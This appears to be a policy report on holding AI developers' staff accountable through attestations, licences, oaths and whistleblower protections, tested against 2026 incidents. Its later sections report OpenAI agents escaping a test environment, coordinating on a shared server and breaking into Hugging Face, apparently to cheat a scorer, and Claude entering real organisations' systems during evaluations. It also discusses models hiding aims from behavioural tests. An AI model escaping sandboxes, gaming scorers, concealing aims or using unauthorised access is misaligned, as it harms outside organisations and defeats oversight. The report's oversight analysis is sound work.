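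TSB's executives each had to sign an attestation that their departments were ready. Abarca's, dated 17 April, was the only one with an extra paragraph about SABIS. It stated that SABIS "is prepared" and had confirmed that it "will have performed its obligations" by the migration. It ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The attestation was part of a 972-page memorandum recommending that TSB go ahead, but neither the memorandum nor the board's other papers included SABIS's letter. The directors therefore could not see how much of Abarca's assurance depended on other companies' expectations.

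TSB moved its systems over the weekend of 20 to 22 April. The customer data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with branch technology. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to resolve it fully. Returning to the Lloyds system was practically impossible. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England.

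The PRA found that Abarca had relied too heavily on the letter. He knew that tests were outstanding but did not ask for an updated confirmation before the final decision. He also did not check whether SABIS had critically assessed its suppliers' answers, or ensure that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after the early faults. The PRA did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. A perjury clause like the one in early versions of SB 1047 would not have applied to him, because he seems to have believed what he signed.

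The PRA set the penalty at 15 percent of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30 percent because he settled, leaving £81,620. That is less than six weeks' pay, though the public finding against him may have harmed him more than the fine did.

Abarca broke the rule by failing to take reasonable steps to oversee the supplier, not by making the attestation. But the attestation was useful evidence because it showed the regulator what he had relied on and when, and how little he had added to SABIS's own claims. A stronger form would have required him to attach the letter, list the unfinished tests and explain how he had checked the suppliers' answers.

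AI developers depend on outsiders too. Suppose a contractor assures a developer's head of security that a test environment has no connection to the internet. She could honestly certify that she believed the contractor, but if nobody had tried to reach the internet from inside the environment, she might still have failed to take reasonable steps. A statement of responsibilities would establish beforehand whether she or the research director was responsible for the environment.

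### How often Britain punishes senior managers

The case against Abarca was the first British enforcement action for a breach of the conduct rules specific to senior managers, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. It came seven years after the regime began. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reported that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and 16 into other people under the regime. Macfarlanes expected more fines within one or two years. Investigations often close without a penalty, so these figures are better evidence of the regulators' interest than of the managers' conduct.

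Regulators have also punished senior managers under the rules that apply to other staff. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, then Barclays' chief executive, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. The FCA later banned him from senior roles for recklessly approving a letter to the regulator that misdescribed his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. Approving the letter was enough to make Staley responsible for it, and his penalty for misleading the regulator was far heavier than Abarca's for trusting a supplier.

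The small number of cases does not show whether the regime works. Managers may take more care because a regulator has their names on file, or they may only keep more records to protect themselves. Either would result in few fines and a lot of paperwork.

The paperwork became the main target of reform. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators proposed simplifying the regime, aiming to halve its burden on firms. The Treasury wanted to repeal the statutory requirement that firms certify less senior staff every year, and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. The regulators proposed giving firms more time to update statements of responsibilities and fill vacant posts. They planned to change their own rules from 2026, but the larger changes needed legislation. The proposals kept the duty to take reasonable steps.

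Slower updates to the statements could be a problem for AI companies. Responsibilities at a fast-growing developer may change several times a year, and an out-of-date statement could name someone who no longer controls the system that failed.

### What an engineer's seal certifies

Civil engineering attaches responsibility to a licence that the engineer keeps when she changes employers, whereas the Senior Managers Regime attaches it to a job. Each US state licenses professional engineers, and applicants usually need an accredited degree, about four years of experience and passes in two examinations. A licensed engineer puts her seal on drawings for a bridge or a public building before construction starts.

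An engineer's seal certifies that she prepared the drawings or directly supervised their preparation, and that she takes professional responsibility for them. It does not guarantee that the building will stand. If the building collapses, whether she is at fault depends on whether she worked with the care expected of a competent engineer. Other engineers can judge this by comparing her calculations with building codes and ordinary practice.

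She must also refuse to seal work that she did not supervise or is not competent to judge. If a client or employer overrules her in a way that endangers life, the profession's code of ethics requires her to notify them and any appropriate authority. Her refusal matters in practice because the local building department will not issue a permit without a seal. The employer can look for another engineer, but that engineer would have the same duty and could also lose her own licence.

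Engineers can be held responsible for a design change that they approved but did not propose. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator proposed hanging the lower walkway from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved the fabricator's drawings without calculating whether the connections could bear that load. Missouri's licensing board revoked the licences of the two responsible engineers.

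One of the engineers argued that it was customary to leave the design of such connections to the fabricator, but a court held that he could not delegate responsibility for them. Abarca was in a similar position when he accepted SABIS's assurances, but the Missouri board could take away the engineers' right to practise without proving that either had lied.

Most software does not need an engineer's seal. Licensing laws focus on people who offer engineering services to the public, and many states exempt engineers who design products for their employer, on the theory that the company is responsible for the product. Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998, but the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading society of computer scientists, opposed the idea because it thought the field lacked the agreed knowledge that a licence would imply. A national licensing examination in software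 engineering began in 2013, but its administrator dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

### Whether AI engineers could have a licence

AI engineering lacks most of what makes an engineer's seal effective. It has no equivalent of a building code and no board that can suspend engineers. If one existed, it would struggle to discipline an engineer for concluding that a model is safe because it behaved well in tests, even if a colleague thought the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

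Standards could develop before a licence exists. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as NIST's risk management framework for AI, may already influence how American courts decide whether a developer was negligent. They also point to aviation, where the software standard DO-178C requires developers to document their work so that others can trace each step. They think these requirements helped innovation by making liability more predictable. But testers can check an aircraft's control software against a specified task, whereas a general-purpose AI model may receive requests its developer never imagined.

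Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify developers' practices, and that Congress could encourage developers to take part by limiting their liability. Their model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The certificate would cover the organisation, not its individual engineers. If the damages from an accident exceeded the cap, the people harmed might not be fully compensated.

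In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma proposes something closer to the engineer's seal. AI engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, and the profession would write technical standards and discipline its own members. Engineers could then appeal to an authority outside the company when a manager told them to approve a product. Licensing would also regulate a huge number of people, including many whose work poses no serious danger. Established engineers might use the entry requirements to keep out competitors, or people without conventional degrees.

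Thomas's proposal for a body similar to FINRA is narrower, since it might license only the staff who sign off on required safety evaluations. That seems easier to run, but losing the licence might not be much of a penalty. A civil engineer who loses her licence can no longer take responsibility for much of the work in her field, whereas an AI engineer could move to another team and keep a similar salary, because most jobs in the industry would not require a licence. The body would need the power to bar serious offenders from other safety-critical work, as the NRC can in nuclear power.

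A licensing body could start with the parts of the job that experts already agree on. It could examine whether an applicant knows how to run a test as described, record every result, preserve the logs and report changes to the model. It could then discipline someone who left out a failed test, without having to decide whether the model was safe. Davis-Besse's letters would have failed even this standard. But few people took the software examination when hardly any employer required the licence, so a legislature or regulator would probably have to require a licensed engineer's signature.

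## Oaths of lawful conduct for all staff, as in Dutch banking

Since 2015, Dutch law has required banks to ensure that all their employees take and sign an oath of good conduct, and that an outside body can discipline those who break the rules attached to it. The oath is the closest existing parallel to a conduct affirmation for AI staff, and it has nearly a decade of published cases. Such an affirmation could cover everyone at an AI company, while a licence for safety engineers would cover only a small part of the staff.

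### What Dutch bankers promise

The oath was a response to the financial crisis. The share of Dutch consumers who trusted financial institutions fell from 53 percent in 2009 to 26 percent in 2014, according to a survey cited in *Evaluatie tuchtrecht bankmedewerkers* (Herregodts, Winter and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation of the disciplinary system. The requirement first applied to bank directors. The government then planned to add employees who dealt with customers or could affect a bank's risks, but the banks' association asked it to include all employees.

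Employees can swear the oath to God or make a secular promise. They promise to work with integrity and care, weigh the interests of everyone involved in the bank, put customers first, keep secrets, not misuse what they know, be open about their conduct and maintain trust in the financial sector. They also promise to follow the laws, regulations and codes of conduct that apply to them. Each promise covers only the employee's own job.

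The oath concerns only future conduct, so nobody has to declare that they obeyed the law last year. Staff can be penalised under a code of seven rules that restates the oath in more detail. For instance, the rule on obeying the law also covers the bank's internal instructions.

A private foundation, Stichting Tuchtrecht Banken, enforces the code. Anyone can report a bank employee to the foundation's director, who can reject the report, investigate it, offer a settlement or bring a complaint before a disciplinary committee. The committee can order training, issue a reprimand, impose a fine of up to €25,000 or ban the employee from banking for up to three years. Either side can appeal. The foundation keeps penalties in a register, normally for three years, so that other banks can check an applicant's record before hiring. The foundation publishes the rulings without the employees' names.

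### Disciplinary cases from 2015 to 2023

| Year | Reports by banks | Reports by others | Settlements | Committee rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 18 | 96 | 0 | 2 |
| 2017 | 112 | 91 | 0 | 13 |
| 2018 | 36 | 328 | 11 | 23 |
| 2019 | 41 | 62 | 7 | 82 |
| 2020 | 36 | 100 | 6 | 22 |
| 2021 | 46 | 106 | 12 | 20 |
| 2022 | 54 | 38 | 8 | 24 |
| 2023 | 45 | 54 | 10 | 28 |
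| Total | 391 | 905 | 54 | 214 |

Reports peaked in 2018 because about 220 of them followed news coverage of a bank's criminal fine under money-laundering law. Rulings peaked in 2019 because most of them came from one group of cases, in which employees had copied customers' signatures. That group produced 76 rulings over two years, and the committee imposed bans.

Herregodts and colleagues examined the other 141 rulings separately. The committee upheld the complaint at least partly in 131 of them and banned the employee in 101, for between two weeks and three years. It also issued 17 reprimands and six fines. Four of the fines were below €400, and the highest was €12,500. Fines in published settlements ranged from €50 to €750.

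The most common offence was looking up customers' data without a business reason, the subject of 42 of the 141 rulings. In 2022 the committee also dealt with employees who transferred money to their own accounts, took confidential data out of the bank's secure systems or claimed expenses for journeys they did not make. Three linked cases that year were closer to the concerns behind the oath. The complaint was that those responsible for a proposal for a chief executive's pay had not given it the moral consideration the oath required.

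Such cases were rare. Herregodts and colleagues found that most complaints concerned obvious misconduct, often apparently by staff who served customers directly. The committee has therefore said little about harder questions, such as when an employee should put a customer's interests above the bank's. Employees had usually left the bank by the time the committee ruled. In 2023, cases that ended with a committee ruling and no appeal took an average of 618 days.

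The system also depends on banks to report their own staff. Banks made fewer than a third of all reports but 95 percent of those that led to complaints. One large bank had reported 215 cases by the time of the evaluation and another only five. This dependence is a serious weakness for anyone copying the system, because a company has good reason to report an employee who steals from it but much less reason to report one who broke the law to its advantage. An AI developer would probably report an engineer who sold its source code, but it might not report one who deleted a bad test result to keep a release on schedule.

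The evaluation advised against leaving the system unchanged and set out three options: repair the procedure, redirect it towards difficult conflicts of interest, or abolish it. It questioned whether disciplinary law suited a workforce with such varied jobs and so little individual freedom, and suggested that internal investigations, employment law and occasional prosecutions might already be enough. But it credited the system with prompting discussion inside banks about what the oath meant. The foundation's independence may also help an accused employee, since a bank that investigates its own staff has its own interests to protect.

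None of this shows how much misconduct the oath prevented. Almost everyone in Dutch banking had to take it, and regulators were tightening supervision at the same time, so a change in behaviour after 2015 could have several causes.

### Experiments on oaths and signatures

Weitzel and Kirchler tested the Dutch oath in a field experiment, reported in *The Banker's Oath and Financial Advice* (2023). They found that reminding financial advisers of the oath led them to give more weight to clients' interests. The experiment is useful because it involved professionals and the actual oath, but a reminder just before a decision may have more effect than a promise made years ago on joining the bank.

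For several years, the best-known evidence on signatures was a 2012 paper by Shu, Mazar and colleagues, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*. In one experiment, people solved puzzles for money and then reported their earnings on a form resembling a tax return. The paper reported that 37 percent of those who signed at the top overstated their earnings, compared with 79 percent of those who signed at the bottom. It also reported a trial with about 13,500 car insurance policies, in which customers who signed first declared about 10 percent more mileage. The paper interpreted this as a sign of honesty, because higher mileage can mean a higher premium.

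*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, a 2020 paper by all five original authors and two colleagues, reported several failed attempts to replicate the finding, including a direct repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

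The failed replications mean that moving the signature line on an AI attestation is unlikely to make signatories more honest. They are weaker evidence about whether to ask for a signature at all, because they mainly compared people who signed in different places on a form.

In a much larger study, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024), Zickfeld and colleagues assigned 21,506 people in Britain and the United States to take one of 21 honesty oaths or none. The participants played an online game in which they could keep more money by declaring less income for tax. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective one nearly halved evasion.

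The wording therefore mattered, although neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best. Oaths that named the behaviour at issue, such as declaring one's income truthfully, tended to do better than general appeals to honesty. A person who has just promised to report all her income cannot easily tell herself that leaving some out keeps the promise. "I will obey the law" makes such excuses much easier. This evidence suggests that staff who run safety tests at an AI developer should promise to record every result, including the failures.

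There are good reasons to think the effect in a company could be larger or smaller than in the game. The players took the oath moments before a simple, private decision about a small sum. An AI engineer might sign in January and face a difficult choice in October, when her manager wants to release a model and the value of her shares could rise sharply. She may share the decision with ten colleagues, each of whom can assume that somebody else has checked the tests. The law may also be unclear, whereas the players knew exactly what they had earned. But the engineer, unlike the players, has a career to lose and colleagues who might notice a lie, which could make the oath more effective.

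### Arguments over an affirmation for AI staff

Supporters of a conduct affirmation can argue that it gives staff clear notice. Many people who build AI models have no legal training and may not know that California law forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A short form listing the main duties relevant to their work would tell them. The Dutch finance minister made a similar argument for including junior staff, saying they had to be fully aware of the rules that concerned them personally.

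The affirmation could also help an employee refuse a bad order. If her manager asks her to remove a failed test from a report to a regulator, she can answer that she has promised in writing not to do so, which may be easier than accusing him of dishonesty. But the promise gives her no protection if he fires her. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, recommends protecting workers who refuse an order that would require them to break a law, rule or regulation. California already protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity, whether or not they have signed anything, so the affirmation would mainly serve to remind them of that right.

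A refusal to sign could be useful evidence. Suppose an engineer declines to sign in March because her team has hidden a test result, and the company dismisses her in April. Her written reason for refusing would show when she objected. Under Ganz and Koch's proposed standard, she would need to prove only that her disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Retaliation would also be presumed under their standard if the company acted within 90 days.

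The most obvious objection is vagueness. An engineer who promises not to steal model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, knows what she has promised, but she cannot be sure her work is lawful while courts are still deciding whether her company may train models on copyrighted books. If the affirmation covers "all applicable laws", it might deter cautious staff from signing but not careless ones.

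Signing could also become a formality. The Council of State, which advises the Dutch government on legislation, warned that having such a large and varied group take the oath could make it a daily routine. It thought what mattered was whether employees followed the rules and whether someone enforced them. A member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, also worried that extending the oath to too many people would erode its meaning. AI developers employ lawyers, recruiters and cooks as well as researchers, and a form broad enough for all of them would contain little about testing models.

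Critics can also object that an affirmation would push blame downwards. The Dutch system disciplines individuals and cannot penalise a bank. The finance minister answered that regulators and civil courts could deal with the banks, which is a fair defence as long as they do. After an incident at an AI company, executives might point to the promise of lawful conduct made by the engineer who configured the test, even if they had given her too little time to check it. As at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, the people nearest the equipment would leave the clearest evidence of what they knew.

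The objections to a general promise by everyone are much weaker against a narrow statement by the staff who run tests, keep records or control access to models, because those employees know what they are signing and can control whether it is true. The narrow statement would also be closer to the oaths that worked in the tax game. Someone other than the employer would still need to receive reports of violations, or the company would choose which ones to pursue.

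### What the US Constitution allows

An American law that required such an affirmation would have to satisfy the Supreme Court's decisions on loyalty oaths. In *Baggett v. Bullitt* (1964), staff and students at the University of Washington challenged two oaths required by the state. One made teachers promise to promote, by precept and example, respect for the flag and American "institutions". The other made state employees swear that they were not "subversive". The Court struck down both as too vague, reasoning that conscientious people would avoid anything that might break such an oath, including constitutionally protected speech and conduct.

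*Cole v. Richardson* (1972), however, upheld an oath. A Massachusetts hospital had dismissed a researcher for refusing to swear that she would uphold the Constitution and oppose the violent or illegal overthrow of the government. The Court accepted the oath because it read the words as a general commitment to live by the constitutional system, with no duty to take specific action.

A promise only to obey the law at work would add the least to employees' existing duties, but it looks more like the Massachusetts oath, and courts would probably uphold it. Courts would be more likely to strike down a promise to "develop AI responsibly" or "protect humanity", because an employee could not know whether publishing a model's weights or criticising a safety rule would break it.

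Requiring staff to attest that "I have obeyed the law over the past year" raises a separate problem under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. An employee who has broken the law must admit it, lie, or refuse to sign and attract suspicion. In *Albertson v. Subversive Activities Control Board* (1965), the Supreme Court held that the government could not force members of the Communist Party to register, because doing so could expose them to prosecution. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), it held that prosecutors could not use statements that police officers had made under threat of dismissal.

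A state could reply that it was regulating an industry, not trying to find criminals. The Court accepted a similar argument in *California v. Byers* (1971), when it upheld a law that required drivers to stop and give their names after an accident. But honestly answering "no" to a question about obeying the law is close to a confession, unlike giving a name. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by asking only for a promise about future conduct, as the Dutch do. The Dutch procedure also leaves employees some room to stay silent. The banking association, NVB, tells staff that a bank must cooperate with the committee's investigation but that they themselves need not.

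These constitutional limits bind the government, so a private AI company can generally make a conduct affirmation a condition of employment and dismiss someone who refuses, subject to labour law and the employee's contract. That changes if the government is behind the demand. In 2006 a federal judge barred prosecutors from using statements by two employees of the accounting firm KPMG, because government pressure had led the firm to threaten to fire them or stop paying their legal fees if they did not talk. If Congress ordered developers to collect affirmations from their staff, employees could make a similar argument.

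### When a signature silences

The Dutch oath includes promises of both secrecy and openness, and an AI company would probably want the same. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred former employees from criticising the company even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions.

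Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and risked losing equity that Gantt put at about $1.7 million. In June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not protect them well enough because those laws focused on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

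A promise to obey the law would not have helped them and might have made matters worse. If an affirmation covers company policies, as the Dutch code does, an employee who sends a safety report to a regulator might appear to have broken it. Four of the Dutch rulings in 2022 concerned staff who had moved confidential data outside their bank's secure systems. Nothing in the evaluation suggests they were whistleblowers, but a company could describe a whistleblower's conduct in the same words. Any affirmation for AI staff would need an explicit exception for lawful reports to the authorities.

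California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 limit what companies can demand of employees. Both prohibit frontier developers from using a policy or contract to stop certain employees from reporting serious risks, and from retaliating against them for doing so. The employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the AI law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to state or federal officials, or to people inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

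The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a software engineer who happens to discover a false test report may not be protected. Contractors and outside auditors generally aren't either, according to a critic whom Gantt quotes. The high threshold for catastrophic risk that limits the ban on false statements also applies here. In Gantt's example, an employee learns that a model encourages emotional dependence and contributes to psychotic episodes. Her warning would probably not qualify as a report of catastrophic risk, because it would concern too few deaths or injuries in any single incident. Other whistleblower laws may still protect her, especially if she reports a violation of law.

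Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The Illinois General Assembly requires them to send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and to share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. This could strengthen an officer's attestation, because she could not easily claim ignorance of a warning the company had to give her.

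### Notices that staff acknowledge

The California and Illinois laws also let developers choose how to tell employees about these rights. A developer can display a notice in the workplace, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and ensure that the employee acknowledges receiving it. A developer that chooses the second method must therefore get a response from its safety staff every year, but the response does not cover their conduct. The Illinois rule takes effect in January 2027.

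An acknowledgement has some of the advantages of a conduct affirmation with fewer of the risks. It gives staff clear notice, and they can truthfully sign it whatever they have done. It also records that the company told them where to report a problem, which makes it harder for a manager to claim that a report to the attorney general was a breach of confidentiality. But people can acknowledge a notice without reading it, and the company can choose to display the poster instead.

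### The federal whistleblower bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people because it covers employees and independent contractors, including those outside frontier developers. They could report violations of federal law, security weaknesses that might let someone steal a model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic colleagues, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House.

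The bill would make contracts that waive these rights unenforceable. It would protect employees who report to government officials or within the company, but not those who go to journalists or campaign groups. Bullock and Arnold think this limit sensibly balances whistleblowing against trade secrets, and add that fears about highly speculative future harms would probably not qualify for protection. An employee with strong evidence of a present danger would therefore have a much stronger claim to protection than one who simply thought her company was moving too fast.

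Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, support the bill but find three gaps. One is that it would help an employee resist a silencing agreement only after she had spoken. They cite a Government Accountability Office report that found sweeping agreements discourage people from speaking even when a court would not enforce them, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. Securities law instead prohibits the agreement itself. Under its Rule 21F-17, the Securities and Exchange Commission can penalise a company for imposing one, even if nobody stayed silent because of it, and has obtained an $18 million penalty in one such case.

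The bill also omits unpaid outside researchers who test models, although a company can cut off their access after an unwelcome finding. It does not expressly mention equity either. Ganz and Koch's guide cites self-reported pay data showing that the median engineer at Anthropic receives about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. Employees can often sell these shares only when the company arranges it. Sayidali and colleagues think a court might treat the loss of such shares as retaliation, but they want a sentence in the bill to make this clear. That sentence would protect an employee who lost her shares for refusing to sign a false safety statement only if the law also protected the refusal.

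In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered an amendment containing nearly the same protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. The protections do not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress does not pass them before the new session begins in January, their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

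## Three draft statements tested on the AI incidents of 2026

An employee can refuse to sign a false safety statement only if its wording is clear enough for her to tell that it is false. The three drafts below differ greatly in how clear they are. They are illustrations and do not come from any bill.

> Draft A: "This model is safe."

> Draft B: "After the tests and inquiries listed, I know of no evidence that this model exceeds the stated risk limits, except as listed."

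> Draft C: "To my knowledge my work complied with the law, and I have reported any breach I know of."

Drafts A and B are safety attestations, and draft C is a conduct affirmation. The table covers four cases from 2026 and shows whether someone at the company could have truthfully signed each draft the day before the trouble began or became known.

| Case and date of signing | Draft A | Draft B | Draft C | Inquiry that could have changed an answer |
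|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents: 10 July, the day before the break-in | Only if she had not heard of earlier alerts | Yes, if she listed the alerts she knew of | Yes, for almost all staff | Ask the staff on call what the agents had done since May |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests: 22 July, the day before its review | Yes, as a sincere opinion | Yes | Yes | Try to reach the internet from the test machines |
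| Australian Medicare portal: 9 September, the day before OpenAI reportedly told the government | Not if she knew of the access | Yes, if she listed the access | Yes, if telling a manager counts as reporting | Ask whether anyone had told the Australian government |
| GPT-6 Astra: 6 August, the day before OpenAI's warning | Probably not, if she knew the tests were inconclusive | Possibly, even with the main question open | Yes | Ask which dangerous abilities the tests could not exclude |

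### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with software tools. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a shared server and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how to cheat the test's automatic scorer.

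OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives an unusually detailed record of what its staff knew and when:

- By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the shared server. Around that time, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the server as a message board.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.
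- On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and engineers made fixes over two days.
- On 7 July, cybersecurity tests resumed. Agents reached the internet again the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

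Whether draft B would have been true on 10 July therefore depended on who signed it and what she listed. The internal team knew about the forbidden internet access, and the responders knew about the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. One of those leaders could have truthfully signed draft B while listing only the compromised server.

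She would have learned more by asking the staff below her a specific question, as a finance chief does when she collects sub-certifications. If she had asked, "Has any model reached a system outside its test environment since 1 May?", they should have answered yes.

The "stated risk limits" in draft B would also have to forbid any model, released or not, from accessing a system without authorisation, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

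Someone who knew of no alerts could have sincerely signed draft A on 10 July. Under the Supreme Court's approach to opinions in *Omnicare*, a signer who did know of the alerts could have misled the reader by leaving them out.

Almost everyone at OpenAI could have signed draft C. Setting up a test with an undiscovered flaw is not obviously unlawful, and few employees would have had reason to think anyone had broken the law. "Breach" is also ambiguous, because security staff use it to mean a break-in and lawyers use it to mean a violation of a legal duty. An engineer who had passed on the June alert could have felt she had reported everything.

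A signature before the tests resumed on 7 July might have been more useful than one on 10 July, but it would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI's timeline shows that three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July, and an evaluation lead could have attached that result to her statement in good faith. But even if the attempts had been independent random trials, three failures would have been consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a success rate as high as 63 percent. She would have needed a much harder test and a plan for noticing if the repair failed. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

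### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes exercises in which Claude had to find a hidden piece of text in a fictional company's systems. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the test environment. Claude entered the real systems of three organisations. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have known about the problem until the company looked for it.

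Anthropic began its review and stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found the three incidents by 24 July, notified Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known the connection was open.

An evaluation lead at Anthropic could therefore have signed all three drafts on 22 July without lying. Her protection under the good-faith exception in the state laws would have depended on whether her belief was reasonable when nobody had checked the connection. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet paths before the tests and monitoring the logs live would have helped to expose the fault. As with the supplier's letter at TSB, she would have been vouching for a system that another company had built.

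Reading a few transcripts would have been a much weaker check. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. The three incidents came from six of the 141,006 test runs in the July review. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six. Anthropic would have needed to sample about 15,000 runs for a 50 percent chance, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise the problem. If draft B lists "a review of transcripts", it must give the size of the sample.

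A letter published by Rep. Casar's office objects that nothing in Anthropic's reply to earlier questions suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. That criticism is fair, since the review followed a competitor's disclosure. However, Anthropic found the incidents before the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed them.

The July account also shows why a signatory needs a duty to correct a statement that was true when signed. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the first search, by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. If Anthropic had signed draft B on 30 July and listed its search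 and the three incidents, the statement would have been true that day but incomplete by the end of August.

Anthropic also withdrew some of its claims about what Claude had believed. In July it wrote that Claude thought the real systems were part of the exercise, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's own words. When researchers reran parts of one incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A signatory can vouch for what a model did and wrote, but could offer at best an opinion about what the model believed.

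### The Medicare portal and GPT-6 Astra

An OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI is said to have learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. If those dates are right, draft C's most important weakness is that it does not say to whom an employee must report a breach, or how soon. An engineer who told her manager in August could have signed draft C on 9 September, the day before OpenAI told the government.

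A better draft would separate her duty from the company's. She could state that she told the incident team within a day of learning about unauthorised access, and the company's lawyer could state when the company told the people affected. If nobody at the company knew about the access in July, neither statement would have revealed it then, and only a search of the agent's logs could have done so.

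GPT-6 Astra raises a different problem, because OpenAI disclosed its uncertainty before releasing the model. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities, which is above the High level it had given GPT-5.3-Codex. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company was delaying Astra's release while it re-examined its safety practices. On 1 September, OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level.

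Someone who knew on 6 August that the tests could not settle the question should not have signed draft A. She might still have been able to sign draft B, because an inconclusive test is arguably not evidence that a model exceeds a limit. But readers would have taken the statement as reassurance, which she could not give. Draft B therefore needs another sentence: "The tests could not rule out the following risks." With that sentence, the completed form would have closely resembled OpenAI's warning.

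Draft C would have been irrelevant to Astra, since every engineer on the project could have signed it before and after the warning.

### What tests can establish

Draft A has a problem besides its vague wording. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that tests of a model's behaviour cannot support some of the claims regulators now want, including that a model has no hidden aims and does not deceive. A test can show that a model has an ability, such as breaking into a server, but a model that hides an aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had the aim. Seth and Sankarapu do consider behavioural tests adequate for measuring bias and for certain narrow limits on capability.

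A simple calculation shows how little a passed test may prove. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim. A model without one passes her test 99 percent of the time, and a model with one passes 90 percent of the time because it hides the aim well. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a model that passes has a hidden aim is

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 0.092.

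The result reduced her estimate from 10 percent to about 9.2 percent. If the test caught half the models with hidden aims, a pass would reduce her estimate to about 5.3 percent.

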